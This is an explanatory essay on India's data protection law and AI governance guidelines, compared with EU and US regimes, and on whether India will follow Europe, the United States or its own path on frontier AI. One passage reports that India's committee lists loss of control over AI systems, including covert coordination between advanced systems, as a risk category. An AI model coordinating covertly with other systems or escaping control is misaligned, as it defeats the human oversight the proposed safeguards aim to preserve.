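# How India's approach to data protection and AI regulation could shape frontier AI governance

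## Indian, European and American rules for data and AI

India is the most populous country in the world and one of the largest markets for AI services, but none of the companies that build the leading models is Indian. Its rules for AI come from a binding statute and a set of non-binding guidelines. The statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act), is based on consent and backed by fines. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. The European Union has binding laws on both AI and personal data, while the United States has no general federal statute on either. It is unclear whether India will follow Europe or America, keep its distance from both or become a counterweight to them, and it became less clear in October 2026, when India's IT minister said that the risks of AI now warrant a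 law.

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, tests, access controls and international agreements that apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples include a duty to report serious incidents to a regulator and a government's right to test a model before its release. Data protection law is a less obvious part of this governance. Developers train their models on enormous collections of text and images, much of it about identifiable people, and chatbot companies store what their users type. Rules about who may process personal data, and on what grounds, therefore partly determine how companies may build and run these models.

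An Indian rule could affect frontier models directly, if a developer changed its product to keep its Indian users, or indirectly, if other governments copied the rule. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) was plainly written in the hope that they would, since it suggests that India's approach could benefit the countries of the Global South, home to most of the world's population.

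### How the DPDP Act works

The Act grew out of *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, in which nine judges of India's Supreme Court held unanimously in August 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, had challenged Aadhaar, the state's biometric identity scheme, and the government had replied that the constitution protected no such right. After several abandoned drafts of a general data protection statute, Parliament passed the Act in August 2023. The government published the rules that put it into operation (the DPDP Rules) in November 2025, after receiving 6,915 comments on a draft, according to *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), a summary from the government's Press Information Bureau.

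*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) has its own names for the parties. The data principal is the person the data is about, called the "data subject" in Europe. If that person is under eighteen, the term also includes their parents. The data fiduciary, or "controller" in European law, decides why and how to process the data. It may hire a data processor to do the work but stays responsible for it. The government can give a company extra duties by designating it a significant data fiduciary, on grounds such as the volume and sensitivity of the data or the risk to electoral democracy.

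A company that offers a chatbot in India would ordinarily be a data fiduciary for its users' conversations, because it decides how that data is used. The Act also covers processing abroad if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. It does not cover purely household use or personal data that people have made public themselves, and the second exclusion matters to anyone training a model.

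Within that scope, a data fiduciary may process personal data only if the data principal has consented or the use appears on a closed list.

A company seeking consent must tell people in a notice which data it wants and for what purpose, how they can withdraw consent or raise a grievance, and how they can complain to the regulator. It must offer the notice in English or any of the 22 languages in the constitution's Eighth Schedule. Consent must be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous", given through a clear affirmative action, and it covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. In the drafters' example, a telemedicine app asks a user for consent to process her data for medical services and to read her phone's contact list. She agrees to both, but her consent is valid only for the medical services, because the app can provide them without her contacts.

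She can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be about as easy as agreeing was. The company must then, within a reasonable time, stop processing her data, make its processors stop, and erase the data unless a law requires it to keep them. Processing done before the withdrawal remains lawful, and she bears the consequences of withdrawing, such as losing the service. In a dispute, the company must prove that it gave notice and obtained consent. Companies that already process her data under an older consent may continue until she withdraws it, but they must give her notice as soon as is reasonably practicable after the Act takes effect.

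The closed list, headed "certain legitimate uses", has nine entries. Most concern public authority or emergencies: state benefits and licences, the functions and security of the state, legal duties to disclose information to it, court orders, medical emergencies, epidemics and disasters. One covers employment, including protecting an employer against corporate espionage. The entry with the widest commercial use allows a company to process data that someone has volunteered for a particular purpose, unless they have objected. For example, a pharmacy may text a receipt to a customer who gave her number and asked for the receipt by text.

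The heading is easily confused with the "legitimate interests" of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, but the two have little in common. Article 6 of the GDPR provides six grounds for processing: consent, the performance of a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the company or a third party. Indian law has no counterpart to the last ground, which lets a company process data without asking anyone if it has a lawful aim, needs the data to pursue it, and can show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Companies commonly rely on this ground for fraud prevention, and AI developers in Europe have relied on it for training.

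Indian law also has no contract ground. A European shop can use a customer's address to deliver an order because the contract calls for delivery, whereas an Indian shop needs her consent or must rely on her having volunteered the address. For ordinary transactions the result will often be the same. The difference matters when a company wants to use data for a new purpose that people neither agreed to nor volunteered the data for. Much AI development involves such uses.

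On paper, the Indian statute is stricter than the European one about why a company may process data, but it is also easier for the executive to loosen. The government may exempt state bodies for reasons of security or public order, and may relieve startups of the notice requirement and several other duties. For five years after the law commences, it may also exempt any data fiduciary from any provision for a period it chooses. Data can be transferred abroad without permission unless the government has named the destination country as restricted. How strict the law is in practice will depend heavily on notifications that ministers can issue without a vote in Parliament.

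### The Data Protection Board and the timetable

The Data Protection Board of India enforces the statute. It can order urgent measures after a data breach, inquire into complaints with some of the powers of a civil court, and impose fines. The central government, not the Board, makes the rules. It also appoints the Board's members for renewable two-year terms, although the statute describes the Board as independent. Appeals go to the tribunal that hears telecom disputes.

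The highest fine is 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees, or somewhat under 30 million US dollars, for failing to take reasonable security safeguards. Failing to report a breach or violating the rules on children's data can bring a fine of up to 200 crore. Most other violations, including processing data without a valid ground, carry fines of up to 50 crore. The fines go to the state, and the Act repeals section 43A of the Information Technology Act, under which people could claim compensation for careless handling of their data. Data principals also have duties, and can be fined up to 10,000 rupees for breaching them, for example by filing a frivolous complaint.

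Hardly any of this is in force yet. The commencement dates that India Code records are these:

- **13 November 2025:** the definitions, the legal existence of the Board and the government's rule-making powers.
- **13 November 2026:** the registration of consent managers, and the Board's power to act when one of them breaks the conditions of its registration.
- **13 May 2027:** everything that touches an ordinary company, from the grounds for processing, notice and consent to the rights of data principals, complaints and fines.

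With one exception for consent managers, the sections that empower the Board to conduct inquiries and impose penalties do not take effect until May 2027. Some accounts, such as Mondaq's legal commentary *Operationalising India's data protection regime*, describe the Board as having these powers from November 2025.

The November 2026 step has partly happened. On 14 November 2026, MeitY opened an online portal for consent manager applications, which go to the Board. A consent manager is a company through which people can give, review and withdraw consent to many data fiduciaries from one place. Rijo (2026) points out in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* that an Indian consent manager owes its duties to the individual, whereas the consent tools familiar from European websites serve the site that installs them. Only companies incorporated in India may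 apply.

The Board, however, had no members when the second stage of India's data protection law began. It existed only as a legal person and a website. MeitY had invited candidates for chairperson and four members on 6 May, but a ministry official told Hindustan Times that the appointments were still not final on 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). The vacancies do little harm while the Board has almost nothing to enforce. If they remain in May 2027, companies will have duties but no one will be able to fine them for breaches.

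MeitY has also tried to bring parts of the timetable forward. In January 2026 it put the idea to Meta, Google, Apple and others, according to *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026), a note from the Indian policy institute Takshashila. Under the proposal, the rules on cross-border transfers and on government requests for information would apply at once. The ministry also wanted to cut the wait for significant data fiduciaries from eighteen months to twelve, according to the law firm Fox Mandal's *India looks to fast-track data protection compliance*. Twelve months would have meant 13 November 2026, and Rijo lists only the consent manager provisions as taking effect that day, so this change at least appears not to have gone through. The main date has held. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), a news agency report of the portal's launch, still gives 13 May 2027 for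 rights, obligations and penalties. The one formal adjustment of the autumn was a narrow order on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities, covered in India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

### The AI Governance Guidelines

India has chosen to govern AI itself through guidance. A first draft, published in January 2025, drew more than 2,500 submissions. MeitY then appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to review the submissions and write the final text.

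The committee took its seven principles, or *sutras*, from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a Reserve Bank of India committee. They are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that are understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Six of the seven could appear in almost any national AI strategy. The exception is "innovation over restraint", which Ravindran and colleagues explain as meaning that, other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.

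The recommendations fall into six areas: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. Much of the text is about getting AI built and used, through subsidised computing power, shared datasets, training for officials and links to India's digital public infrastructure (the shared national systems for identity, payments and data exchange). The committee considered most of the harm from AI to be covered by existing law. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code can deal with deepfakes that impersonate someone, and the DPDP Act governs the use of personal data to train models without consent. The committee therefore saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage", and advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they prove necessary.

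It preferred voluntary commitments, some of which might later become compulsory, and what the government calls a techno-legal approach. This means building legal requirements into technical systems, for example as consent records or content labels. It also called for graded liability and a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report their own failures without fear of penalties.

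India plans to regulate applications of AI through each sector's regulator, not the underlying technology, and this is its most important choice for frontier models. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans answers to the Reserve Bank, but the model's developer has no duties based on the model's capability. The committee did consider the kinds of danger that worry frontier researchers, listing loss of control over AI systems among six categories of risk, with covert coordination between advanced systems as one possible cause. It proposes human oversight at critical points, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers where events move too fast for people, as in algorithmic trading. These safeguards are all for whoever deploys a system, and none requires a developer to test a model before release or show anyone the results.

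The committee proposed that three bodies implement the framework. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across the government, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group, and the existing IndiaAI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and represent India abroad. The institute's suggested functions do not include the power to demand access to a model.

Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* dates the coordinating body's creation to 13 April 2026. Economics had become more prominent, as the body's new name suggests. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists the Chief Economic Advisor and the secretary for economic affairs among the members. The Principal Scientific Adviser, whom the committee had suggested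 as chair, is an ordinary member.

The committee had wanted the Reserve Bank, the competition authority, the telecom and securities regulators and the Data Protection Board to sit on AIGEG. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that the government left all of them out. Their absence is hard to reconcile with a design that relies on those same regulators for enforcement. The expert committee that supports AIGEG followed within days, with MeitY's secretary as chair and industry associations among its members, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

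Some of India's AI measures are binding. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary from February, lists the 2026 amendments to the IT Rules among the existing safeguards. The amendments bind online platforms and speed up the removal of deepfakes and other synthetic content. They deal with what AI systems produce and how that content spreads.

### The European Union

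The EU regulates both data and AI models. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, including to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike India's fixed maximum, the European maximum can therefore rise with a company's turnover.

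The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts most AI systems by the risk of their use and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties.

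The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, a year after providers' duties began, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed easing the regulatory burden. Its package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It would also confirm in the GDPR that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. The proposal did not change the start date of the duties on general-purpose models, which are the part of the European regime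 that matters most for frontier governance.

### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of India's rule that processing personal data needs a legal ground before it begins. A company may generally collect and use personal information unless a law forbids it. Congress has passed laws for particular fields, including health records, financial institutions and online services for children under thirteen. The Federal Trade Commission also pursues companies for unfair or deceptive practices, which in privacy cases often means breaking their own promises. Around twenty states have general privacy laws. These typically let people see and delete their data and opt out of its sale or its use for targeted advertising, and require prior consent only for sensitive categories of data.

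There is no federal statute on frontier models either, and the states have again moved first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the act must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within fifteen days. Each violation can cost up to a million dollars. New York has passed a similar law that applies from January 2027. It is uncertain how long such laws will last, because an executive order of December 2025 instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

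Meanwhile, a federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that licensing has emerged in practice anyway, and the Commerce Department's use of export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models supports that reading. A developer can decline a voluntary request, but doing so is risky when the same government can block its product by other means. American control of frontier models therefore rests largely on executive discretion, which can be severe and can change without a vote.

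In their survey of foreign frameworks, Ravindran and colleagues described the European regime as one of "stringent requirements" and the American one as "pro-innovation", a word they also used for India's. On data, however, India's rules are closer to Europe's, as the table shows.

| | India | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis for using personal data** | Consent or one of nine listed uses, from 13 May 2027 | Six grounds, including contract and legitimate interests | No general requirement; sector laws and state laws, mostly with a right to opt out |
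| **Binding duties on frontier models** | None specific to them; general laws apply | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; for systemic-risk models also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No federal statute; safety frameworks and incident reports in California, and in New York from 2027; federal access before release is nominally voluntary |
| **Regulator** | Data Protection Board (no members by mid-November 2026); MeitY and sector regulators for AI | National data protection authorities; the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models | Federal Trade Commission, sector agencies and state authorities |
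| **Maximum penalties** | 250 crore rupees under the DPDP Act; none under the AI guidelines | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million (GDPR); 3% or €15 million (general-purpose models) | Vary by statute; $1 million per violation under California's frontier law |

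## The arguments that India will follow Europe or the United States

India's data law resembles Europe's, while its AI guidelines share much of their vocabulary with Washington's. Some observers therefore expect India to follow Europe and eventually regulate AI models roughly as it is about to regulate personal data. Others expect Indian policy to settle around the country's technology partnership with the United States. The outcome matters to developers of frontier models because, if India adopted duties like the EU's, they would have to provide similar tests and documents in two very large markets. If India sided with Washington, fewer governments would be enforcing rules like the EU's.

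### The case for Europe

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either because companies apply them everywhere or because other countries copy them. Data protection is one of her main examples. Her theory is general, and those who argue that it will hold for India cite the wording of the DPDP Act, the needs of Indian exporters, and the talks between New Delhi and Brussels.

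India's data protection law borrows from the wording of the GDPR. The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and India's Parliament kept all four conditions and added "unconditional". It also kept the division between controllers and processors, the application to foreign companies, and the rights to access, correct and erase data. Significant data fiduciaries will have to appoint a data protection officer and carry out impact assessments, as many European companies have done since 2018. MeitY has spent years drafting in these terms and may well use them again when it writes rules for AI.

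Exporters have a more practical interest in India following Europe. Indian outsourcing companies handle payrolls, insurance claims and customer records for European clients, and the GDPR restricts sending such data out of the EU. Transfers are simplest when the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, which lets companies send personal data to a country without further safeguards. The Hans India's *Data, Trade and Diplomacy* explains that the country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Without an adequacy decision, the European client normally signs standard contractual clauses with its supplier and has to assess whether local law, including surveillance law, would undermine those clauses. India had no adequacy decision when it concluded a free trade agreement with the EU in January 2026, so its suppliers faced a burden that Japanese and South Korean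 suppliers did not.

The Indian government has long wanted the EU to recognise its data protection as adequate. IAPP's *Commission requires changes before adequacy declared*, a note on earlier trade talks, describes this recognition as a key Indian demand that the Commission was not ready to grant. An Indian spokesperson said at the time that the changes Brussels wanted could take a long time and require legislation. India has since legislated. Brazil, another large democracy with a statute modelled on the GDPR, secured mutual recognition of adequacy with the EU in early 2026, creating an area of free data flows for 670 million consumers, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Daily News*.

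India's relations with the European Union have also grown closer. The EU's *Towards 2030* (2026), an agenda that leaders endorsed at a summit in New Delhi on 27 January, lists technology alongside trade and security as an area for joint work. According to CADE's *EU and India deepen digital cooperation at the 16th EU–India Summit*, several of the summit's outcomes concern how the two sides will align digital systems, data and innovation frameworks. ERA Portal Austria's *EU and India deepen technological partnership* (2026) reports that the EU-India Trade and Technology Council agreed in July to open formal negotiations on India's association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

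That same month S. Krishnan, the civil servant who heads MeitY, said that India had "exchanged notes" with the EU on what AI regulation could look like, according to an interview summarised in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). This is weak evidence that India will follow Europe, because in the same sentence he named Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI and semiconductor supply chains, as another partner in those exchanges. A shared research programme also does not require the partners to adopt the same law.

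### State agencies, the Data Protection Board and EU adequacy

The two data laws differ most in how they treat the state, and the difference grew as India redrafted its bill. In 2018 a committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, proposed letting security agencies process personal data only under a law made by Parliament, and only where necessary and proportionate. The government's 2019 bill would instead have let ministers exempt an agency by an order with written reasons. Srikrishna warned that this could turn India into an "Orwellian state". Under the Act that Parliament passed in 2023, the government needs only to issue a notification to exempt an agency.

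The grounds for exemption in section 17 include security, public order and friendly relations with foreign states. An exempted body has no duties under the statute, not even to keep the data secure, and the exemption also covers the central government's use of any data the body passes to it. Parliament also freed state bodies in general from the duty to erase data on request. People can still go to court, because *Puttaswamy* requires any intrusion on privacy to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. But they would have to litigate case by case, often without knowing that an agency holds their data.

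The Data Protection Board is poorly placed to fill the gap. Under the DPDP Rules, a committee headed by the cabinet secretary, India's most senior civil servant, recommends the chairperson, and a committee headed by MeitY's secretary recommends the other members. The government picks the two outside experts on each committee and decides whether to renew members' two-year terms. In the EU, members of a data protection authority must have terms of at least four years and may not take instructions from anyone. Indian public bodies are among the country's largest holders of personal data, so the Board's members will be judging the conduct of the government they depend on for reappointment.

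Both features affect India's chances of an adequacy decision. Before approving a country, the Commission must examine its rules on government access to data, the remedies available to individuals, and whether it has an effective and independent supervisory authority. The EU's Court of Justice struck down arrangements for transfers to the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance and the lack of redress against it. The Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023, after the United States had limited surveillance by executive order and set up a special court to review complaints. India could make similar changes, but its ministers would have to give up discretion they gained over several drafts of the law.

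India might also obtain an adequacy decision without changing its rules for Indians' data, including any that developers use to train models. Japan obtained its decision in 2019 partly by adopting supplementary rules that protect data arriving from the EU, and India could likewise adopt special rules for Europeans' data. We could then infer little about Indian AI policy from an adequacy decision.

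India's data protection Act currently exempts Indian companies from most of its duties, though not from security safeguards, when they process the data of people abroad under a contract with a foreign client. An outsourcing company with European clients therefore follows European rules because its clients insist on them. The European Commission may well object to the exemption, since an adequacy decision would cover this data. But the exemption suits exporters, and it removes much of their reason to lobby for a more European law at home.

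Trade negotiators did not try to close the gap either. In Article 9.5 of the India-EU agreement, both sides recognise privacy as a fundamental right and confirm that each may set its own level of data protection (Ministry of Commerce, India, *Chapter 9 Digital Trade*, 2026). They postponed the contentious question of cross-border data flows to a review after five years, according to *India-EU Free Trade Agreement*, an analysis by the New Delhi think tank CSEP. India hopes the agreement will take effect in early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *India continues US trade talks, eyes early 2027 rollout of EU FTA* (2026). If the five years run from then, the review will take place in about 2032.

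Indian governments seem willing to discuss data with trading partners as long as the talks don't affect Indian law. India declined to join the G20's Osaka Declaration on the free flow of data, The Hans India reports, but in 2022 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates to promote data flows that respect each side's own law. In *Digital gaps to fill in trade pacts*, George and Kishore (2026) find that India's trade agreements contain little on digital matters in general, and that the agreement with the EU covers less than the one with Britain.

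The argument that India will follow Europe is even weaker for AI. According to a report by the news agency IANS, published on Prokerala, the government "has consistently maintained" that it does not intend to replicate the AI Act. The wording is the agency's, not Krishnan's, but it agrees with the AI Governance Guidelines, which saw no need for a separate AI law. In October 2026 the IT minister changed his mind about whether to legislate, but he gave no sign that he had come to prefer the European model.

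### The case for the United States

In *India and the United States*, published days after India joined the US-led coalition Pax Silica in February, the foreign-policy scholar Raja Mohan (2026) argues that India should align with the United States. He contends that no other partner can offer India as much computing power, scientific depth or speed of private innovation. In January 2025 the Biden administration had placed India in the middle tier of a planned export regime that capped its imports of AI processors. The Trump administration rescinded the regime and later invited India to join Pax Silica. American companies were also committing large sums to projects in India, including a planned $15 billion Google AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Mohan writes that India still talks about global AI governance but has paired the talk with a "hard-nosed focus" on building its capabilities with American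 help.

Raja Mohan's argument is about technology. He does not claim that India will copy American statutes, and Washington has not asked it to. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected global governance in favour of "AI sovereignty" at the AI summit in New Delhi that month. He meant that partners should combine American technology with their own data, languages and companies. To support a forecast about regulation, the argument also needs a reason why a country that buys American systems would refrain from regulating them. Two joint statements and considerable trade pressure are possible reasons.

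### What India signed in February and June 2026

On 20 February 2026 India became the tenth country to sign the Pax Silica declaration. It also signed a bilateral addendum, the joint statement on the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership. The Wire reports that Krishnan signed for India, alongside the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, and Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative.

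In the text printed in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), both governments "pledge to adopt and mainstream" regulatory regimes that advance innovation and promote investment. They "aim to champion" a pro-growth environment in which companies can test, deploy and scale AI rapidly, and intend to pursue a global approach that is "unapologetically friendly" to entrepreneurship. They do not define a pro-innovation regime, name any measure that either country should repeal or avoid, or set a deadline. They also do not mention data protection, licensing or the testing of models.

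Some of the coverage claimed more than the text supports. NDTV reported that policy analysts saw an attempt to set an alternative template for global AI governance. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* described a pledge to align the two countries' regulatory systems, but the governments made no such pledge. Each promised that its own rules would favour innovation. The EU could say the same of its AI Act, whose first article lists support for innovation among its purposes.

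The Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership of 25 June 2026 has far more signatories than the February text and weaker wording. Thirty-five countries, including India, signed it at the second Pax Silica summit in Washington, according to a PTI report in Deccan Chronicle, *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" that advance innovation and promote investment, but they no longer "pledge to adopt" anything. The drafters also removed "unapologetically", "rapidly" and a passage about moving beyond the "paralysis of fear", and added workers, citizens and communities to those a pro-growth environment should help.

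Neither statement appears to be legally binding. Treaties normally contain obligations and terms for entry into force and withdrawal, whereas here the governments describe only what they aim, plan, seek and intend to do. The February "pledge" is India's firmest commitment, but it is political. India could pass an AI law with compulsory safety testing without breaching either text, as long as its ministers could plausibly describe the law as good for innovation.

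MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarized the June text as committing countries to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations". That contrast is closer to Helberg's speeches than to the wording governments signed. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), he told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Patel's *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (2026) also quoted him as saying that the future of AI would depend on "who builds first" and not on who regulates first.

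Membership of Pax Silica is even weaker evidence of what rules a country will adopt. The EU joined at the same summit while continuing with its own regulatory framework, as Brussels Report observed. Helberg called the initiative "very flexible" in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), and ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found few tangible outcomes. India has since signed another Pax Silica text, the San Francisco Declaration, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. The declaration concerns protecting critical technologies and supply chains, and the European Commission was expected to sign it too.

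### American pressure through trade

Tariffs give Washington leverage over India that joint statements do not. The Week's *The last mile home* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Indian and American negotiators were still discussing digital taxes, data localisation (requirements to keep certain data inside the country) and the regulation of online platforms, and that India's priority was to keep its freedom to govern these matters. In November, American trade officials visited several ministries in New Delhi, including MeitY, to discuss AI, intellectual property and financial services. Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026) quotes an Indian official as saying these meetings were not part of the formal negotiations. Washington still regards the subjects as trade barriers that India should address with or without a deal. The trade economist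 Biswajit Dhar told the newspaper that such informal talks often matter more than formal ones because they guide what negotiators later take up.

The "data safety" in that headline probably has little to do with privacy. The officials discussed "regulatory data protection", which in trade talks usually means exclusive rights over the test data that drug companies submit to regulators. The Department of Pharmaceuticals also took part in the discussions.

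Refusing Washington could be expensive for India. Hindustan Times' *India, US to wrap up three-day talks on first phase* (2026) says a report by the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 25 per cent on imports from India, perhaps capped at 17 per cent if the two sides reach a deal. But concessions may not bring much certainty. On the day India joined Pax Silica, Gor promised that American tariffs would soon fall to 18 per cent, and a few hours later the US Supreme Court struck those tariffs down. Business Standard's *India-US deal may be inked after Washington settles its tariff framework* (2026) reported that by November India was waiting for Washington to settle a new tariff framework before signing even an interim deal.

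India has made concessions on digital rules before. From April 2025 it abolished a 6 per cent levy on online advertising sold by foreign companies, most of them American, as trade talks with Washington were beginning. Its early data protection bills also contained much stricter localisation rules than the Act. These precedents suggest that India might soften an AI rule that singled out American companies or made them move data and servers. They are weaker evidence that it would soften safety duties. Californian and EU rules already require the largest American developers to report serious incidents, so Washington would find it harder to present a similar Indian requirement as discrimination.

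### Washington's own controls on frontier models

Some who study the relationship expect India to align less closely with the United States. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, welcomes the declaration but expects India to keep hedging against "crippling dependence" on American technology. He writes that if India shut Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecom equipment.

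A bigger difficulty is that American policy has changed. According to The National, the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic barred "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order stayed in force until 1 July. India and the other signatories therefore endorsed pro-growth regulation in Washington while the American government was barring their citizens from two of the most capable models in the world. At the summit, Helberg defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing such models. India's delegation raised concerns about sudden cut-offs, and Krishnan received what he described to the press as an assurance on continued access.

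He is in charge of India's AI policy, and in the July interview he cited the United States as a reason to regulate. The country had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, he said, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models". He took this as evidence of a worldwide shift in thinking, and said that India needed "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow", provided that they did not stifle innovation.

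Krishnan's point is a good answer to anyone who cites American practice as a reason to do nothing, but it has limits. The Commerce Department restricted who could use two models but did not write general rules for how companies build or sell AI, and Helberg kept urging other governments to regulate lightly. India also cannot copy an export control on models that its own companies do not make. It could still copy the method by asking developers for early access to their models and letting ministers decide case by case. The Indian government already has this kind of wide discretion over personal data, so it might find following the United States in this way easier than adopting a detailed European code.

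### What each view predicts

Neither view implies that India will strictly enforce its consent rule against AI developers, since even the European Commission favours letting them rely on legitimate interests instead of consent to train on personal data. If India follows Europe, it would probably add that ground to the DPDP Act, along with its balancing test. It would probably also narrow the exemption for state agencies and make the Board independent, in the hope of an EU adequacy decision. If India follows the United States, it would probably simply exempt developers, keep allowing data transfers abroad and leave the Board weak. A looser rule on training data would fit both forecasts, but the conditions attached to it would help show which is right.

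If India followed Europe on **deployment**, developers' duties would depend on a model's capability, regardless of its use. Developers would have to document and evaluate their most powerful models and report serious incidents to an Indian authority. If India followed the United States, companies could launch models there without meeting general conditions. Sector regulators would deal with particular uses, and the government would occasionally intervene on security grounds. Any testing before release would be voluntary, at least in name.

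If India followed Europe on **law**, it would pass a general AI statute with categories of risk, a regulator that can demand information from developers, and fines large enough to matter to them. If it followed the United States, it would pass no such statute, or at most a short one on catastrophic risks, like California's, and would leave much to the executive. The minister's announcement in October 2026 that AI's risks warrant a law is compatible with either approach. Once there is a draft, the regulator's powers and the duties on developers will be better evidence of which one India is following.

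## The arguments over an independent Indian model

Many Indian officials and commentators reject the choice between the European and American models. They think India is already building a third model, which other developing countries will find cheaper to run than the European one and more substantial than the American one. Some sceptics doubt that India has a model at all. Others think India depends too much on foreign technology to act independently of the countries that supply it.

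### The case for a third model

In *The Third Way*, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan starts from Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires*, which describes an American digital order driven by markets, a Chinese one driven by the state and a European one driven by rights. Matthan thinks the American and Chinese orders are more alike than they look, because both leave technology companies to run the digital world, although China supervises its companies strictly. The EU writes detailed rules, but its legislators are always reacting to harm that has already happened. Matthan would keep Europe's aims and write them into the code of shared digital systems, so that any application that connects to those systems has to comply.

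Matthan was writing about data, but the Indian government has since applied the same idea to AI, calling it the techno-legal approach. In January 2026 the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser released a white paper on it, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, as Asia Insurance Post reported. The paper describes "command-and-control" law as insufficient for systems that adapt, spread quickly and cross borders, according to a summary by Independent Directors Databank (2026).

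Supporters also defend India's reliance on sector regulators, who know their industries and already have powers over them. Some have started work. On 30 October 2026 the telecom regulator published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems. *TRAI & AI* (Shishir Kumar Rai, 2026) treats these guidelines as a roadmap for AI governance in India.

The third model also has different priorities. Vinod Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, contrasts India with advanced economies where the capabilities of frontier models and strategic competition dominate the discussion. He writes that the discussion in India is more about what AI can do for farmers, patients and pupils, many of whom do not speak English. Rai, a former Comptroller and Auditor General, believes the country is no longer content to be a large market for other people's technology and wants to be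 a "rule-shaper".

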